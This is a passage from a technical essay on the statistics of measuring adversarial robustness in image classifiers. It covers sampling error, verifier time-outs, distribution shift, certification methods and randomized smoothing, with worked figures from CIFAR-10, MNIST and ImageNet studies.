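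For example, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling errors are ±0.48 and ±0.86 points. The second is larger only because 73.71% is closer to 50%, where binomial variance is greatest.

The confusion probably comes from a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, which shows that learning a robust classifier can take many more training examples than learning an accurate one. The "arbitrarily large sample complexity" for adversarial robustness mentioned in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) is also the number of examples needed for learning.

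The theorem uses the same kind of normally distributed data as the summing classifier, except that the learner doesn't know the class means. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates. In the +1 class, each coordinate has a mean of either 1 or −1, and in the −1 class all these signs are reversed. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as the weights of a weighted sum. For a typical draw of training examples, the normal formula for robust accuracy gives these results:

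| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 | Above 99.9% | About 30% |
| 10 | Above 99.9% | Above 99% |

After one training example, the noise in each weight is about five times as large as the value the learner is trying to estimate. This hardly affects standard accuracy, because the errors in 10,000 weights mostly cancel when the classifier computes its weighted sum for a new input. It affects robust accuracy much more, because the adversary can move that sum by the radius times the total of the absolute weights, and errors don't cancel in that total. Averaging more training examples shrinks the errors, which reduces how far the adversary can move the sum.

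The difference grows with the number of coordinates, d. In the theorem, the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), slowly enough that one training example is sufficient for standard accuracy. The number needed for robust accuracy at a fixed radius grows roughly as √d. If the example above had 100 million coordinates and a noise level of 50, one training example would still be enough for standard accuracy, but a robust accuracy of 99% would take about 500 examples.

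A better learning algorithm can't avoid this. By the theorem, when the number of training examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half. In the proof, the learner's best estimates of the class means, given the training examples, are a vector z for the +1 class and −z for the −1 class. With few training examples, every entry of z is smaller than ε, so the adversary can subtract z from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples.

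The result depends on the data distribution. The same paper studies a second family, in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer value, which undoes every perturbation with an ℓ∞ radius below 1, so one training example is enough for robust accuracy too. The paper suggests this is one reason robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

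On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the paper resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of the test images. More training data seems to help. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that robust accuracy on the test set fell late in training without generated images, but not when networks were trained on 20 million of them.

But these findings don't change how many test points an evaluation needs. In the first row of the table, the learner had far too little data to produce a robust classifier. With a perfect checker and 1,000 test points, an experimenter could still measure the classifier's robust accuracy, which was close to zero, to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

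### Small test sets

Experimenters often check only part of the test set because checking robustness can take so long. A network can classify 10,000 images in seconds, but for one network, α,β-CROWN spent more than 16 days on the images it could not resolve. The RobustBench demonstration gave a score of 52% on 50 images, with a sampling error of about ±14 points. For the 5,000 images in the ImageNet evaluation, the sampling error is about ±1.4 points.

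Evaluations of language models also have sampling error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and reports intervals of ±12 to ±14 points for success rates near 50%. Pooling the results into groups of 200 narrowed the intervals to between ±5.5 and ±6.9 points.

Small test sets can also change rankings. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked ImageNet networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack on each of 100 random subsets of 10,000 images. The rank correlation with the ranking from all 50,000 images averaged 0.907, where 1 would mean the same order. Subsets of this size have a sampling error of only about one percentage point, so they should mainly reorder networks whose scores are very close.

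### Choosing a network on the test set

The binomial interval also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the classifier. This assumption is easy to break in adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust error under PGD fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end. A developer who saves copies of the network during training therefore has a strong reason to choose the best one, and may be tempted to use the test set to find it. According to Rice and colleagues, the robust error of 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their training method depended on choosing a copy this way.

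Most of the difference between 43.2% and 51.4% is real, since the network does get worse late in training. To measure how much comes from choosing the checkpoint on the test set, Rice and colleagues compared that choice with one made on separate validation images. For the one network they tested, the robust error was 46.7% with the test-set choice and 46.9% with the validation choice, so choosing on the test set made the network look better by only 0.2 points, or 20 images.

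Hoeffding's inequality suggests why the effect can be so small. Its intervals hold for k classifiers at once if we replace ln 40 with ln(40k). With 10,000 test images, the interval widens from ±1.4 points for one classifier to ±2.0 for 100 and ±3.0 for a million. However, this works only if the developer fixes the list of classifiers before seeing any results. A developer who uses each test result to design the next classifier can fit the test set much faster.

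Using the test images to choose or tune an attack does less harm, because the share of images on which the attack succeeds is still a lower bound on the test-set gap. The tuned attack may find fewer adversarial examples on new images, but that would be a weakness of the attack and wouldn't make the classifier more robust on those images.

Researchers have looked for signs that years of reusing the same test sets have distorted standard accuracy on the main benchmarks. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new test set as similar as possible to the original, and found that most networks' accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower on it. The newer and more accurate networks lost less, although we would expect reuse to make the newest networks lose the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and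 colleagues therefore attribute the drop to small differences between the old and new images.

*Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a statistical test of whether a network is independent of its test set, and found no evidence that two well-known networks had overfit to the ImageNet test set. This is reassuring about standard accuracy, but robust accuracy may be more prone to such overfitting, because it changes so much during training that it matters more which copy of the network is chosen.

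### What happens when the data change

A confidence interval describes only the distribution that the test images came from, and a small change in how people collect images can change accuracy much more than sampling error does. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures closely. Standard accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

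Robust accuracy can fall further. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested hundreds of networks on altered data, including four alternative collections of CIFAR-10-style images and 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. The table shows five of the networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The robust accuracies come from attacks, so each gap is a lower bound on the true gap for the images tested.

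| Rank by original robust accuracy | Standard accuracy: original → altered | Robust accuracy: original → altered | Gap: original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.25% → 76.04% | 70.76% → 44.49% | 22.49 → 31.55 points |
| 3 | 92.16% → 74.88% | 67.77% → 42.48% | 24.39 → 32.40 points |
| 28 | 89.69% → 71.57% | 59.80% → 36.74% | 29.89 → 34.83 points |
| 76 | 84.92% → 66.51% | 52.68% → 31.68% | 32.24 → 34.83 points |
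| 111 | 83.34% → 64.96% | 43.33% → 25.35% | 40.01 → 39.61 points |

On the altered images, all five networks lose 17 to 18 points of standard accuracy, but the loss of robust accuracy ranges from 18 points for the weakest network to 26 for the strongest. The strongest network's gap therefore grows by nine points, while the weakest network's gap hardly changes. The two gaps differ by 17.5 points on the original images and by only about eight on the altered ones.

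The networks' ranking is more stable than their scores. Robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on most kinds of altered images well, and Croce and colleagues also found a clear positive correlation. But one network in *OODRobustBench* lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

Retraining on the new data doesn't make robust accuracy stable either. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, pushed the colour values in CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1, so that 0.6, for example, became about 0.91, but the objects remained recognisable. They then trained and tested new networks on the altered images. Robust accuracy under PGD was 79.7%, compared with 43.2% for networks adversarially trained on the original images, while standard accuracy was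 80.0%, compared with 85.4%. The measured gap shrank from 42.2 points to 0.3.

Ding and colleagues explain why altering the images can affect the two accuracies differently. If an alteration can be reversed, a classifier could in principle undo it and then classify as before, so the best possible standard accuracy stays the same. But the alteration changes the distances between images, which robust accuracy depends on. A gap measured on one set of photographs may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on photographs with different contrast or lighting, even with the same training method.

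### A guarantee from a million noisy images

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) try to give a stronger guarantee for inputs outside the test set. It would cover many levels of robustness at once and account for the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen label.

For each input in a large random sample, a checker returns the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The method keeps only this distance and the classifier's confidence, so each input becomes a point on a two-dimensional chart. For any chosen distance and confidence level, the inputs classified with at least that confidence but robust only to a smaller distance all lie in one corner of the chart.

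The method needs an ε-net, a sample with at least one point in every corner whose probability is above a chosen failure rate. The ε here is that failure rate, not the radius of an ε-ball. If an ε-net has no points in a corner, the probability that a new input falls in that corner is at most the failure rate.

The sample size needed depends on how complicated the family of corners is, which statisticians measure by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the corners can pick out every possible subset, and here it is 2. The number of pixels doesn't affect the sample size, because all the corners lie on the same two-dimensional chart whatever the inputs look like.

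Blohm and colleagues use two sample sizes. With PGD as the checker, they allow a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which requires 989,534 samples. With auto_LiRPA, a slower program that proves lower bounds on the distance, they allow 1 in 400, which requires only 31,635. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a single corner chosen in advance would need about 53,000 samples at the PGD failure rate and the same confidence level. Covering all the corners at once takes almost 19 times as many.

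The final guarantee is meant to hold with a probability of at least 99%. Under this guarantee, when PGD is used, fewer than 1% of inputs above a given confidence level have a robustness distance smaller than the smallest found in the sample at that level. With auto_LiRPA, the limit is 5%. The guarantee doesn't apply at the highest confidence levels, where the sample contains too few inputs.

Because PGD can miss the nearest adversarial example, a guarantee based on it describes only how new inputs would fare against PGD.

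The sample is also a problem. Nobody had a million fresh CIFAR-10 images, so Blohm and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images, picked from them at random and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/256. This gave about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photographs. If a kind of photograph is missing from those 10,000, adding noise won't produce it. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 independent photographs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is three times the rate allowed here.

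The paper includes a theorem for samples from a slightly wrong distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the correct distribution and the sampled one give to any event. With the PGD settings, the limit of 1% becomes (0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ). If Λ is 0.001, the limit rises to about 12%. If Λ is 0.005, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Blohm and colleagues don't estimate Λ, so the experiments have to show whether the noisy copies are good enough.

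Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters, and compared the guarantees with results on the ordinary test images. The test results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs and not in the other 19. If each run had a 1% chance of failing, we would expect two or three failures. Some of the 19 may be due to chance in the comparison, because few test images have very high confidence. They point out that one set of validation images accounts for five of the six failures for one MNIST design. Most of the failures were slight, and the highest measured failure rate was 1.7% where the guarantee allowed 1%.

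The method is less useful for measuring the gap. It counts an unchanged prediction as robust even if the prediction is wrong. An upper limit on the share of unstable predictions is also an upper limit on the gap, since every input that counts towards the gap has an unstable prediction. But the method gives a limit only for distances at which the sample contains no failures. If a network is vulnerable on 20% of images at the radius of interest, the sample will contain many failures. A simple count on 10,000 independent images would estimate the gap to within a percentage point.

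### Testing on generated images

Image generators could provide as many test images as an experimenter wants. Li, Chen and Ho use generated images to compute the GREAT Score. For each image, they subtract the highest probability the classifier gives to a wrong label from the probability it gives to the correct one, and replace negative results with zero. They then multiply by √(π/2), about 1.25, and average over all the images. The calculation runs the classifier only once per image, and was 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same images.

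The paper's claim that the score is a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example can't be right for every network. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large number, as in the gradient-masking example, leaves its adversarial examples unchanged but moves the highest probability close to 1, so nearly every correctly labelled image scores almost 1.25. The paper's "calibrated" version rescales the outputs in a similar way, to make the ranking agree better with an attack, and raises one network's score from 0.124 to 1.116.

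The sampling error isn't negligible, because the experiments use only 500 generated images. Each image's score lies between 0 and 1.25, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about ±0.08. The two CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench score 0.507 and 0.534 before calibration, a difference too small to separate them given that interval.

More images would reduce this error but wouldn't make the generated images more like real ones. The paper tests the effect of this difference by running AutoAttack on both real and generated images. For all 17 CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, robust accuracy was higher on the 500 generated images than on the real test images. The difference ranged from 4.9 to 14.2 points and averaged 10.8, while the sampling error for 500 images is about three points. The networks also ranked differently on the two sets of images,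 with a rank correlation of 0.73. On ImageNet, four of the five networks had lower robust accuracy on the generated images and one had higher, so no fixed correction would convert results on generated images into results on real ones.

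## How wide is the range for the gap once both kinds of error are counted?

Most evaluations leave some points unresolved and use a finite test set, so both errors apply at once. On the test set itself, the gap is smallest if every unresolved point is robust and largest if every one of them has an adversarial example:

standard accuracy − empirical robust accuracy ≤ gap ≤ standard accuracy − certified accuracy

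The two ends differ by the share of unresolved points. Sampling error then widens the range at both ends.

The MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, which took Tjeng and colleagues the longest to verify, has one of the widest ranges. It mislabels 418 of the 10,000 test images. The solver found adversarial examples for another 1,018, proved 6,919 robust and ran out of time on the remaining 1,645. The standard error is therefore 4.18% and the robust error is between 14.36% and 30.81%, so the gap is between 10.18 and 26.63 percentage points.

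A second verifier, from the developers of this network's training method, proved robustness for 372 of the images on which the solver had run out of time. That lowers the top of the range to 22.91 points. Used alone, the second verifier did worse than the solver, showing only that the robust error was at most 34.77%. It still helped because the two programs failed on different images.

Sampling error extends the range by about 0.6 points at the bottom and 0.8 at the top, so the population gap lies between about 9.6 and 23.7 points. Four times as many test images would halve the sampling error, to about 0.3 and 0.4 points. The other 12.7 points would remain, because the same programs with the same time limit would still leave about 12.7% of the new images unresolved.

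### What more data can't settle

Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data could only narrow it to a range. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that econometricians separate this problem from sampling error. They first suppose that they know the exact distribution of everything they can observe, and ask what they could work out from it. They can learn no more than this from any finite sample. Manski takes the term "identification" in this sense from the economist Tjalling Koopmans.

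An experimenter testing a classifier observes one of four outcomes for each image: mislabelled, broken, proved robust or unresolved. With unlimited test images, the experimenter would know the exact probability of each outcome, but would still know the gap only to within a range, because the gap is the probability of "broken" plus some unknown part of the probability of "unresolved".

Surveys have the same problem when people refuse to answer. If 40% say yes, 40% say no and 20% refuse, the share of the population that would say yes is between 40% and 60%, however many people the survey reaches. Some people will never answer, but a complete verifier would settle every point given enough time, so the range for the gap depends on the programs and the time limit as well as on the network.

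| | Standard accuracy | ε-robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check for each test point | One run of the classifier | A search for an adversarial example and an attempt to prove that none exists |
| Possible verdicts | Correct or wrong | Robust, not robust or unresolved |
| Direction of error on the test set | No error | Attacks can only overestimate it; sound proofs can only underestimate it |
| Effect of more test points | Sampling error shrinks towards zero | Sampling error shrinks, but the share of unresolved points stays about the same |
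| Effect of more computing per point | None | Fewer unresolved points |

The range can be so wide that it is almost useless. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has no proofs of robustness, so its test-set gap could be anywhere from 19.97 to 93.68 percentage points.

A gap of 93 points is implausible, because the attacks would have to have missed an adversarial example for every image that survived. But ruling it out requires an assumption about how often the attacks miss. If they missed at most 10% of the vulnerable images, the gap is at most 19.97 / 0.9, or about 22.2 points. If they missed 43%, as PGD did on the worst of the digit networks, the gap is about 35 points. The 10% limit is more plausible for a modern collection of attacks, but it is still an assumption.

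### Which of the two errors is larger?

Tjeng and colleagues left some images unresolved for six networks. The table gives each gap's range on the test set, then its wider range for the population. The figures for the network with 500 ReLUs include the second verifier's proofs.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Gap on the test set | Unresolved images | Gap with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
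| MNIST, 0.1 | Larger convolutional, provable bound | 1.54 to 1.55 points | 0.01% | 1.3 to 1.8 points |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional, adversarial | 3.25 to 6.25 points | 3.00% | 2.9 to 6.7 points |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Fully connected, 500 ReLUs | 10.18 to 22.91 points | 12.73% | 9.6 to 23.7 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Larger convolutional, provable bound | 12.96 to 13.03 points | 0.07% | 12.3 to 13.7 points |
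| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Convolutional, provable bound | 10.70 to 11.06 points | 0.36% | 10.1 to 11.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual, provable bound | 4.36 to 4.67 points | 0.31% | 4.0 to 5.1 points |

For four of the six networks, sampling error adds more to the width of the range than the unresolved images do, so a larger test set would help most. For the adversarially trained network and the one with 500 ReLUs, the unresolved images add far more.

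Tjeng and colleagues also altered the network with 500 ReLUs to make it easier to verify. Many of its weights were close to zero, so they set the smallest ones to exactly zero and rescaled the rest. After they removed 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's, the standard error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of images on which the solver timed out fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The gap for the altered network is between 10.81 and 14.04 points.

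As with certified training, this gives the gap of a different network and doesn't improve the estimate for the original. A developer free to choose between them could use the altered network and would know much more about its robustness than about the original's. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights left only 0.79% of images unresolved, but the standard error rose to 4.93% and the gap to at least 13.04 points.

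### How a range can hide a ranking

Two of the MNIST networks have the same design but were trained differently. The one trained with a provable bound has a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62% on the test set at a radius of 0.1. The adversarially trained one has a robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%, so it could be almost three points worse than the first or slightly better.

The adversarially trained network has the higher robust accuracy only if it is robust on at least 284 of its 300 unresolved images. We have no random sample of those images from which to estimate the share, so we can't rule this out, even if it seems unlikely. Comparing only certified accuracies would rank the other network first by 2.83 points, but that lead could be due entirely to images the solver didn't finish.

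Even so, we can tell that the adversarially trained network has the larger gap, at least 3.25 points compared with 2.49 for the network trained with a provable bound. The adversarially trained network also has higher standard accuracy (99.04% against 98.11%), so its accuracy can fall further under attack and still be higher than the other network's robust accuracy.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference in gaps. The adversarially trained network has at least 76 more vulnerable images. At most 574 images can be known to be vulnerable for one network but not the other. Even with 574, chance would typically change the difference by about 24 images.

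### More points or longer checks?

An experimenter with a fixed amount of computing time can check more images briefly or fewer images thoroughly. In *More Data or Better Data?*, Dominitz and Manski (2017) study a general version of this choice, in which a researcher divides a budget between ways of sampling the same population. They ask how to split spending between collecting more data and improving its quality.

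For the network with 500 ReLUs, the solver took an average of 312 seconds per image, or about 36 days for the whole test set. Suppose the experimenter had another 108 days and used only the solver's own results, with 1,645 images unresolved.

Using the extra time on 30,000 new images would halve the sampling error and narrow the range by about 0.7 points. The same time would give each of the 1,645 unresolved images another 95 minutes, on top of the 20 it has already had. Those longer runs would have to settle only 73 of the images to narrow the range by the same amount. We can't know in advance how many they would settle, but the second verifier's 372 proofs suggest that many of the images could be settled.

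Testing fewer images could even narrow the range. Using a random quarter of the test set would double the sampling error, which would widen the range by about 1.5 points. But the experimenter could then spend the 27 days saved on the roughly 410 unresolved images in that quarter. Resolving more than about 9% of them would make the range narrower overall.

A better plan might be to check all the images briefly, then pick some of the unresolved ones at random for much longer checks. Suppose the experimenter picks 100 of the 1,645 unresolved images and runs the solver on each until it finishes. Another 36 days would allow more than eight hours per image. If 30 of the 100 were vulnerable, the estimated gap would be 10.18 + 0.30 × 16.45, or about 15.1 points, with a sampling error of about ±1.6. That range is about three points wide, compared with about 18 for the solver's first results.

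This plan works only if the long checks resolve nearly all the chosen images. If 20 of the 100 were still unresolved, they would add 3.3 points to the range. The experimenter also has to choose the 100 images at random, because those that look easiest to resolve may be unusually robust or unusually vulnerable.

### What happens if the unresolved points are left out?

Dropping the unresolved images and computing the gap from the rest gives a single number that doesn't reflect the uncertainty those images create. For the network with 500 ReLUs, dividing the 1,018 broken images by the 8,355 that the solver settled or the network mislabelled gives a gap of 12.2 points.

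But this calculation assumes that the unresolved images are vulnerable at the same rate as the others. If half of them were vulnerable, the true gap on the test set would be 18.4 points. Whenever the known gap is small, dropping the unresolved images gives a result near the bottom of the range, regardless of how many of them are vulnerable.

Unresolved images are probably unusual. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran verifiers on the same images at many radii. They found that the hardest checks were at radii close to the one where the first adversarial example appears. The images that time out at a given ε are therefore likely to have their nearest adversarial example at a distance close to ε, just inside or just outside the ball.

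Choosing images that are easy to verify causes the same bias before the experiment begins. Bosman and colleagues got results for too few CIFAR-10 images, but decided against adding others just because a verifier could handle them, since the results would then not have applied to images in general.

### The ranking also depends on the radius

All the ranges so far are for one radius. The critical ε of an image is the largest radius at which the network still labels the whole ball correctly. If we knew it for every correctly labelled image, we could work out the gap at any radius:

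gap at radius ε = standard accuracy × share of correctly labelled images with a critical ε below ε

Which of two networks has the larger gap can depend on the radius. One example, measured on 100 training images, comes from Bosman and colleagues' study of 12 fully connected MNIST networks. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all the images it labelled correctly, and another was robust on 93% of those it labelled correctly. At 0.04, these shares fell to 49% and 66%. The first network's gap grew from zero to about 50 points, while the second's grew from about 6.5 to about 32.

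The first network does better at a radius of 0.012 but worse at 0.04, so the choice between them depends on which radius is tested. The sampling error is large with so few images, but the second network's lead at 0.04 is slightly too big to be explained by chance alone.

To estimate a critical ε, Bosman and colleagues ran a binary search over 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399. The search halves the remaining range after each check, moving to larger radii if the verifier proves robustness and to smaller ones if it finds an adversarial example. They did this for the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out those a network mislabelled, and limited each check to one hour.

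Searching for the critical ε took far more computation than checking one radius. For the training images, the search took an average of 12.7 checks and 10,162 seconds of processor time per image when it ran one check at a time. At that rate, one processor core would need more than three years to find the critical ε for all 10,000 MNIST test images on a single network. Running up to eight checks at once shortened the average wait from 9,781 to 4,433 seconds but raised the processor time to 27,234 seconds, partly because some of the checks were unnecessary.

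The estimates were precise for these networks. A time-out or other error widened the range for the critical ε in only 61 of 2,301 cases. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, meaning one in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. The test also found no significant differences between training and test images.

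Bosman and colleagues suggest that experimenters might therefore be able to judge a network's robustness from a small number of images. But a statistical test comparing two groups of about 100 images each detects a difference only if, at some radius, the observed shares of robust images differ by about 19 percentage points or more. Such a test can easily miss a real difference, so it is far too coarse to show that the gaps on training and test images are the same.

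The results were much less precise for adversarially trained networks. For the least robust of the 12 designs, errors affected about 5% of test images after ordinary training and 31% to 35% after adversarial training. For convolutional MNIST networks trained with PGD, errors affected at least 98% of test images.

For 47% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the verifier couldn't determine at any radius whether a convolutional network trained with PGD was robust. For the others, the largest radius with a proof of robustness and the smallest with an adversarial example were 0.046 apart on average, or about 12/255. The uncertainty about a typical image's critical ε was therefore larger than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

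### Fixing the failure rate instead of the radius

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues have the experimenter choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 5% of the images the network labels correctly, instead of choosing ε. The robustness margin is the largest radius at which the network stays within that rate. At this radius, the gap equals the chosen failure rate times the standard accuracy. The ranking can still change with the failure rate.

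The margin is a quantile of the critical ε values, so its interval can be read from the sorted values. For 100 images and a failure rate of 5%, a 95% interval runs from the second-smallest critical ε to the eleventh-smallest. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A second method assumes the distribution is log-normal and calculates the interval from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms.

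Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three of the MNIST networks, using critical ε values they had already computed for 1,000 images. They drew samples of 10 to 850 values, repeated each draw 1,000 times and checked how often two networks' intervals were separate and in the right order. The log-normal method ranked networks reliably with about 100 images, while the sorted-list method needed at least 200. At the earlier study's average time per image, 200 images would take about 24 days of processor time per network.

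With fewer than 20 images, the sorted-list method often declared a winner between two equally robust networks, because the whole interval can lie above the true value. This happens when every image has a critical ε above the true 5% margin. With 20 images, the chance of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It takes 72 images to reduce it to 2.5%.

Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding images until the two intervals no longer overlap. This avoids unnecessary checks when one network is clearly better, but it also makes the intervals more likely to separate by chance when the networks are equal. They tested only fixed sample sizes, so the error rate of this stopping rule remains unknown.

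The log-normal method may also save less work on adversarially trained networks, where it would help most. It gave accurate results even for the one network of the original 12 that had failed the log-normal test. But none of the three networks had adversarial training, and most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks in the earlier study also failed that test. For those networks, an experimenter would be safer using the sorted list, which needs 200 or more images, and would often have only a range for each image's critical ε.

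## Does random sampling inside the ball make the gap easier to measure?

Running a classifier on random perturbations takes little compute, but it nearly always fails to find adversarial examples. Researchers have found two other uses for it. One is to build a new classifier whose worst-case behaviour follows from its behaviour under random noise. The other is to ask what share of a ball is adversarial, instead of whether the ball contains any adversarial example. Both give quantities that are easier to measure, but neither is the original classifier's gap between standard and robust accuracy.

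### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. In symbols, g(x) is the label c with the highest P[ f(x + η) = c ], where each entry of the noise η is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an adversary can move x without changing g's label. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label at every point within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

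R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The other labels can have a probability of at most 1 − p_A between them, so we can always use the simpler radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is at least 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, and smoothing needs only the labels f returns, so it works for networks of any size and design. A verifier, by contrast, has to analyze the network's ReLUs.

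### How noise can rule out every perturbation

The proof is simplest with two labels, A and B. Suppose f returns A for at least 90% of the noisy copies of x, and the adversary moves x by δ. The noisy copies are now centred on x + δ, and g still returns A if f returns A for more than half of them.

To be safe, we assume that f is as bad as the 90% condition allows, so it returns B for 10% of the copies of x. The most harmful places to return B are the points whose likelihood grows by the largest factor when the adversary moves the centre by δ. This factor increases in the direction of δ and doesn't change at right angles to it, so the worst f returns B everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

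The flat boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. After a move of length ‖δ‖, the worst f returns A with probability Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). This probability is about 61% for a move of length 0.5, so A is still the most likely output, and it falls to 50% only at 0.64. Every other f that meets the 90% condition returns A with at least the same probability after the same move.

The proof assumes the worst possible decision boundary in every direction, so the noise samples don't have to land in the direction of an adversarial example, as they would in a search for one.

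For a classifier with two labels and a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. For example, an input that sums to 5 lies at an ℓ2 distance of 5/10 = 0.5 from the summing classifier's boundary. With σ = 0.5, noise leaves the input's label unchanged with probability Φ(1), so the theorem gives a radius of 0.5.

### Certifying with a finite number of noisy copies

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called CERTIFY:

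1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as a guess at g(x).
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true value.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the label may have won step 1 partly by luck, and reusing those copies would overestimate p_A.

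If σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the limit is about 89.7%, which gives a radius of 0.63. If 90 of 100 copies get the label, the limit is about 77.5% and the radius is 0.38.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit on that label's probability is about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 1.9, so CERTIFY can't certify a radius of 2 for any image, however robust g is. The paper's summary table lists 19% certified accuracy at that radius under σ = 0.5, but its detailed table lists it under σ = 1, which must be right.

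### From approximate to true certified accuracy

A verifier's proof is certain if the program is sound. CERTIFY can be wrong about an image through bad luck alone, with a probability of up to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the share of test images that it certifies with the correct label the "approximate" certified accuracy. Their Appendix D turns this share into a lower bound on the true one, which is g's robust accuracy on the test set:

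true share ≥ ( c − α − √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / n ) − ln(1/ρ) / (3n) ) / (1 − α)

Here c is the approximate certified accuracy, n is the number of test images, α is CERTIFY's failure rate, and ρ is the chance that the bound itself fails. The first α allows for the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the possibility that a run produces more than expected.

On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the approximate certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 49%, measured on every hundredth image in the validation set, or 500 images. With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction reduces this to a lower bound of about 48.0%, a difference of about five images. On 10,000 images, the correction would be only about a quarter of a percentage point.

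### Even standard accuracy becomes an estimate

For a smoothed classifier, even the label of an unaltered image is an estimate. When they need only the label, Cohen and colleagues use PREDICT, an algorithm that needs less computation. It returns the most common label among the noisy copies if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains. The table gives its results on ImageNet for σ = 0.25.

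| Noisy copies per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

When PREDICT abstains, we don't learn whether g classifies the image correctly. With 100 copies, we can tell only that g's standard accuracy on these images is between 65% and 77%, ignoring PREDICT's small error rate. With 10,000 copies, we can narrow that to 69% or 70%.

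Cohen and colleagues give 67% as the standard accuracy that goes with the certified 49%, but 67% is probably too low for g. It is the share of images that CERTIFY labels correctly, and CERTIFY abstains unless one label wins more than half of the copies. With 1,000 possible labels, g can be right when its label wins only 40% of the copies. PREDICT's results suggest a standard accuracy of about 69% or 70%, so the upper limit on g's gap should be nearer 21 points than 18.

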